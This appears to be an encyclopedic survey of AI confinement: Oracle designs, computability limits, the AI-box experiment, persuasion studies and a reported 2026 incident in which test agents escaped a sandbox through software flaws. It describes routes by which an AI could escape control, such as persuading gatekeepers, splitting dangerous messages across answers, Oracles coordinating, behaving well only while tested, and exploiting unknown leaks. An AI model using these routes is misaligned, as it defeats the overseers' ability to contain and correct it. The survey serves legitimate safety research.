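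The simplest form of capability control is physical isolation. The Oracle runs on a machine with no network connection or robot arms, and gives its answers through a single channel. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom think keepers should always isolate the machine, but that isolation alone will not make an Oracle safe. However well the machine is isolated, people read the answers and act on them. An Oracle might pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes, make threats, or give advice whose side effects eventually lead to its release. A government that ran its economy on an Oracle's forecasts might find it hard to refuse the Oracle a faster connection to the markets.

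Keepers can restrict the answers, for example to yes or no. This leaves less room for persuasion, but it makes the Oracle less useful, and the information in the answers still accumulates. Twenty yes-or-no answers can select any one of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, messages. That is barely enough to spell a four-letter word, but if the questions settle the details of a machine that the keepers then build, the answers select one design out of about a million. A hostile Oracle could select the most dangerous design on the first attempt, while twenty coin tosses would select it about once in a million attempts. The same arithmetic applies to a long run of Yampolskiy's safe questions, if their effects combine.

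Resetting means erasing what the Oracle has learnt from its questioners, after every question or every few. This prevents the Oracle from studying them over many conversations and adjusting its approach. It doesn't protect against a single answer that does immediate damage. The questioners also still remember earlier answers, which may change what they ask next, and the reset Oracle may infer from the new question how far its predecessor got.

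Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom don't cite Lampson, but two of these methods closely resemble his. Resetting makes the Oracle memoryless. Restricting its answers limits channel capacity, although Lampson offered that compromise for covert channels, and an Oracle's answers are a legitimate channel. Both methods protect less with an Oracle than they did in 1973. A memoryless service couldn't store the customer's data until its owner called, but an Oracle can still, in effect, store information in the people who question it.

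Keepers could also put the Oracle in a virtual world, as Chalmers suggested, so that it knows little about the real one. But an Oracle that knows nothing about the real world can't answer questions about it, and every question reveals something about the people who ask. The Oracle might also notice flaws in the simulation and infer that somebody built it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warn against relying naively on this method.

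Motivational control would matter most if the other methods failed, since an Oracle that didn't want to manipulate anyone would need less confining. Accuracy is the obvious aim to give it, but an Oracle that cares only about accuracy has a reason to acquire more computers or to make events easier to predict. Keepers might check an Oracle's answers by putting the same question to several Oracles and comparing the replies, though agreement is reassuring only if the Oracles have not found a way to coordinate.

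Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found the results generally discouraging because every method except isolation was insufficient, problematic or even dangerous. They still thought an Oracle was safer than an AI free to act in the world, partly because keepers can combine so many methods on a boxed system, and they wanted research on highly intelligent AI to explore the Oracle model. Their survey covers far more uses of an AI than Yampolskiy's protocol does, but unlike his protocol, it doesn't calculate how much harm a bad answer could do.

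### Armstrong's later oracles

Five years later, in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs meant to be safe even under pessimistic assumptions. They assume that the box is perfect, that the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it, giving it the highest possible reward. An Oracle that maximises reward will choose such an output unless the design prevents it.

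Their **counterfactual Oracle** answers as if nobody will read what it writes. Suppose the keepers want to know a quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter.

1. The Oracle outputs a number, o.
2. With some small probability, the system erases the answer, which means that it hides the answer from everyone.
3. If there is no erasure, the system gives the Oracle zero reward and shuts it down. Only then do the keepers read o.
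4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads o. An automatic judge waits until the true value of F is known and rewards the Oracle according to how close o was.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One example is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². The Oracle therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving its honest estimate of what F would be if nobody read the answer. Manipulating the keepers does not increase the reward, because they read the answer only after the Oracle has received zero reward.

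This avoids the conflict between masking and usefulness. The keepers don't determine the answer and need not keep it short. They remove the Oracle's incentive to exert influence through the answer, so the design is closer to motivational control than to confinement.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Here, a published prediction partly fulfils itself. A company that would have made b with no prediction makes 0.7b + 0.6p if the Oracle publishes a prediction of p. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the Oracle predicts 6. An Oracle rewarded for matching the profit made after publication would do best to predict 10.5, which comes true only because it was published.

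The network learnt only from the erased cases, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error stayed above zero when the public saw the predictions, because it was predicting what would have happened if the public had not seen them. So the incentive worked as intended, but the experiment is no evidence about a system that could manipulate people, because this network could not.

People often want a prediction that ignores its own effects. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle to identify future risks, where a good prediction is one that people read and then prevent from coming true. The paper proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

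The original design needs real erasures, which limit what the keepers can ask. The judge must be able to settle the question automatically, and the Oracle must not be able to manipulate it. To learn whether a treatment works, the keepers must be prepared to test it after an erasure, without having seen the prediction. They also cannot put an erased question to a second Oracle, because the first might expect this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Training is also slow. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, the Oracle needs 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 results.

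The design also depends on the Oracle pursuing the reward its designers specified. A trained system might instead learn to pursue something that usually accompanied reward during training. If that goal led it to try to influence its readers, zero reward would not deter it.

The **low-bandwidth Oracle** may choose only from a list of answers that its keepers believe cannot lead to its release. They might allow only yes and no, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. They read every answer and reward the Oracle once they can judge the result. Each reward must depend on a single answer, because otherwise the Oracle could gain by giving a series of answers that are dangerous only in combination.

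This Oracle can handle questions whose answers are hard to score automatically. For example, its keepers could ask which research project is most likely to succeed, fund the one it recommends and another chosen at random, and reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice does. But people see the answers, so self-fulfilling predictions are possible again. If an Oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy that share and prove the Oracle right. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the Oracle gives one.

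Splitting an answer between several Oracles is not a safe way around the limit on message length. Suppose the keepers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second, but each might send a half that is harmless by itself and dangerous when combined with the other. To prevent this, the keepers must check the first half, reward the first Oracle and shut it down before they start the second. If half an answer means nothing by itself, they can't check it, so they can't safely ask for the second half.

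## Whether a superhuman system can be confined

People who think nobody can confine a superhuman system rely on four main arguments. One comes from the theory of computation. The others concern the person who talks to the system, the leaks its keepers don't know about, and the keepers' reasons for releasing it.

### Computability

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that "total containment is, in principle, impossible". They use "containment" to mean a control strategy that stops a system from acting whenever its action would harm people and otherwise lets it act. This requires a procedure, which they call Harm, that always determines correctly, in finite time, whether running any given program on any given input will harm people.

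They show that Harm can't exist by comparing it with the halting problem, the problem of deciding, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, with no effect on the outside world, and then, if T stops, does something that harms people.
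3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops on I.
4. Apply Harm to the new program. The result settles whether T stops on I.
5. These steps work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can solve it, Harm doesn't exist.

To apply this to a superhuman system, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system must be able to simulate any program and that its input, the state of the world, can be arbitrarily complex. Checking the system would then be as hard as checking every program.

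The proof is correct, but it rules out only a procedure that works for all programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that a program which prints one harmless sentence and finishes is predictable. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement either, yet people have proved Pythagoras's theorem. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which calls powerful AI uncontainable, grants that the proof covers only the general case of arbitrary programs.

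Some particular programs are still very hard to check. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which has been an open question since the eighteenth century.

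CSER also rejects the added assumption. It argues that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, yet this does not make people unpredictable in principle, and that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. The first point is convincing, because a system that can simulate a harmful program is not necessarily likely to run one. But an AI restricted as the second point suggests would lose much of the value of current AI agents, which comes from writing and running programs.

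A better reply is that a checker may refuse whatever it can't prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof depends on requiring the control strategy to allow every harmless action. Pérez-Acle shows that keepers can drop this requirement if they have a machine-checkable list that contains every program they must allow and none they must refuse. Operating systems already use this approach. The verifier for eBPF, a way of adding small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only programs it can prove safe.

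Refusal by default also answers a worry raised by Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors. He says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that keepers would not know whether a silent checker was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, which would make the checker "unusable". The keepers could set a time limit and treat silence after it as a refusal. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checkers are possible but say a small rate of error would remain. With refusal by default, all of those errors can be refusals of harmless programs.

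But the checker will also refuse some useful programs. Pérez-Acle proves that every checker that never approves an unsafe program must refuse some safe program about as long as the checker itself, and he shows how to write one. The program runs the checker on its own code and does something unsafe only if the checker approves it. The checker therefore can't approve it, so the program is safe but refused. Such cases are rare among programs that nobody designed to cause trouble. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one that he could identify. A hostile superhuman system would be writing programs to defeat the checker, so these figures can't be used to predict its behaviour, but a sound checker would still not approve its unsafe programs.

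Isolation doesn't require this kind of prediction. Lampson's supervisor blocks the channels whatever the tax program tries, so it doesn't have to work out whether the program will try to leak the payroll. Pérez-Acle shows that if each program may run only for a fixed time, a checker that is always right can't, in the worst case, be much faster than running the program in a sandbox (a closed environment) and blocking the forbidden operation when it comes. Sawsan Haider also argues that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable, but she defines such control as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements, which is more than confinement requires.

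Prediction becomes necessary again when people mean to use the system's answer. If the answer is a program for controlling a hospital's drug pumps, the keepers have to judge what the program will do outside the box. They can refuse programs they can't verify, but if the answer is a new drug, there may be nothing to verify formally, because the harm depends on biology they don't understand. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't address this difficulty, because it assumes somebody has already specified what counts as harm.

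### The person at the terminal

Even if a machine has no leaks, someone has to read its output, and a superhuman system might persuade that person to release it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, devised a game called the AI-box experiment for people who were sure they could refuse. He played the AI and talked with another player, the gatekeeper, in a private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse to let him out for any reason or none. Yudkowsky offered the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for holding out to the end, but both gatekeepers let him out.

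Yudkowsky later wrote fuller rules. The person playing the AI may not offer real bribes, and the gatekeeper must release the AI deliberately, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing certain words doesn't count. Nobody may publish what was said without both players' consent. He wanted secrecy so that readers couldn't say they would have resisted that particular argument. The secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the gatekeepers gave in to something that would move a real keeper or to something that works only in a game, such as a plea to let the public learn a useful lesson. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

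Yudkowsky described three further games in *Shut up and do the impossible!* The gatekeepers had offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first game, lost the next two and then stopped playing. Justin Corwin ran 26 games and also won some but not all. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing*, Corwin set no time limit and approached his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's subjects had come to him.

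Yudkowsky's three wins in five games count against the claim that no words could change a determined person's mind, but they are very weak evidence of how often it would happen. His rules give one gatekeeper sole power over the release and forbid him to walk away or consult friends, whereas a real project could require several people to approve a release and let them leave or seek advice. The gatekeepers in the first two games also knew that letting Yudkowsky out would cost them $20 at most. But a person was playing the AI, and a superhuman system would presumably be more persuasive.

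There is now much better evidence on how persuasive AI systems are in general. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments, whose plans they published before collecting data. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best performers could win up to £1,000.

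| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points, compared with neutral chat | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with neutral chat, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

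Neither result is closely comparable to persuading a gatekeeper to release an AI. The participants had not promised to refuse, nobody had warned them about their partner, and they lost at most a pound by giving way. Many moved a few points along a scale, whereas a gatekeeper would have to take a definite step against his instructions. The nearest comparison is with participants who initially opposed the proposal. Of those who talked to an AI, 48 per cent ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the persuaders' group. But a gatekeeper would have to break a commitment to colleagues, while these participants only changed their opinion on a policy.

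The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. This gives gatekeepers little protection, because an AI needs to persuade a gatekeeper only until he acts. It could also talk to the same people every day, which the study didn't test.

The most useful finding for confinement is that limiting an AI's output, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed on theoretical grounds, can weaken its power to persuade. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and this number correlated closely with persuasiveness across the groups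 of persuaders. But the slowed AI was still about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and participants were poor at telling its false claims from its true ones.

Changing who can release the system therefore helps more than choosing strong-willed keepers. If the person who reads the system's answers cannot release it, and several people who never talk to it must agree before anyone does, persuading the reader is not enough. Yudkowsky listed games with a committee of gatekeepers as a variant for others to try. The reader could still pass the system's argument on to the people who decide.

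### Leaks that nobody has found

Lampson doubted that designers could find every channel through which a program might leak information. His doubt is an argument against relying on any box to confine a superhuman system, because the system might find a leak that no person has thought of. Nobody can test a box against such a system until one exists, and if the box fails that test, the system might escape.

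Passing tests cannot prove that a program is safe, as Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. An exploit is an input that makes a program do something it is never supposed to do. A single exploit proves that a program is unsafe, but proving it safe means ruling out exploits among all possible inputs, which no finite list of tests can cover. Kang and Kim prove that any automatic search that must eventually stop will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs, even if an AI trained on every known exploit chooses what to try. A better AI would find more exploits within the same search limit, but its failure to find one would still not prove that the program is safe.

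A mathematical proof of safety can cover every input, and Kang and Kim accept no other route to certainty. They add that a proof moves the remaining risk elsewhere instead of removing it. The risk can lie in differences between the real machine and the proof's description of it, such as the disk quotas that Millen's model left out.

Engineers usually answer that an imperfect box can still be worth building. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy take this approach in *The AGI Containment Problem*, which describes the requirements for a container for testing an AGI, the existing mechanisms that could help, and the weaknesses of those mechanisms. In 2017 they followed it with guidelines for developers of containment software. A container for testing only has to hold the next system while people find out whether it is dangerous, and that system may not be much more capable than the last.

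This is a good answer as long as capability rises in small steps, because developers can use each generation of systems to attack the box meant for the next. It is much weaker if one system is far more capable than anything that has attacked the box before. Confinement could also fail without a breakout if a system recognised the test and behaved well until its developers released it.

Alexey Turchin argues for confinement as one layer of protection among several, to be used only a limited number of times. Limiting use helps because the chance of at least one failure grows with each use. If a box has a 1 per cent chance of failing on each use, independently of other uses, it has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten uses but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. Adding layers also reduces the risk. If three independent layers each miss one escape attempt in ten, together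 they miss one in a thousand. But a superhuman system would look for a weakness that the layers share, such as a person who administers all of them, and the combined miss rate could then be closer to one in ten.

### Keepers who open the box

A secure box protects nobody if its keepers decide not to use it. A confined system is less useful than a free one, and the more capable it is, the more its keepers give up by confining it. They might connect a system to the internet because investors want a product, even if nobody has been manipulated. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Yampolskiy's advice that an AI should never leave its box "regardless of circumstances". Keepers who followed that advice would accept the loss of usefulness indefinitely.

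Competition makes the problem worse. A developer that confines its system bears the whole burden, while much of the protection goes to other people, and a rival that skips confinement can release a more useful product sooner. One careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. If ten developers each independently had a 95 per cent chance of keeping their systems confined, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 60 per cent. In practice, their decisions would influence each other, and the first release would put pressure on the others to follow.

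This argument applies to any safety measure that is expensive for the developer who adopts it, and it doesn't show that confinement is technically impossible. The natural remedies are also social, such as laws or agreements that bind every developer, with inspectors to check compliance. Developers would accept a few months of confinement for testing more readily than permanent confinement, because a delay costs them less than losing the product. But temporary confinement helps only if the tests can show that a system is safe to release, so it leads back to the problem of a system that behaves well because it recognises the test.

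### The failures of 2026

In July 2026, according to Kang and Kim's account of the published reports, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment escaped and attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment beforehand.

The agents escaped over an ordinary network connection, through the one component that had limited internet access, by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. Nothing in the account involves a covert channel. Lampson's rule of total isolation would have removed this way out.

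These agents were not superhuman. If they could still find unknown flaws in a tested environment, a superhuman system could presumably find more, so the incident supports the argument from unknown leaks. It also shows that a developer may accept a connection to the outside in an environment it calls isolated. The incident provides no evidence on whether a machine without any network connection could hold a superhuman system. It also does not suggest that covert channels are harmless, because agents that can leave through a network connection have no need to signal through processor load.
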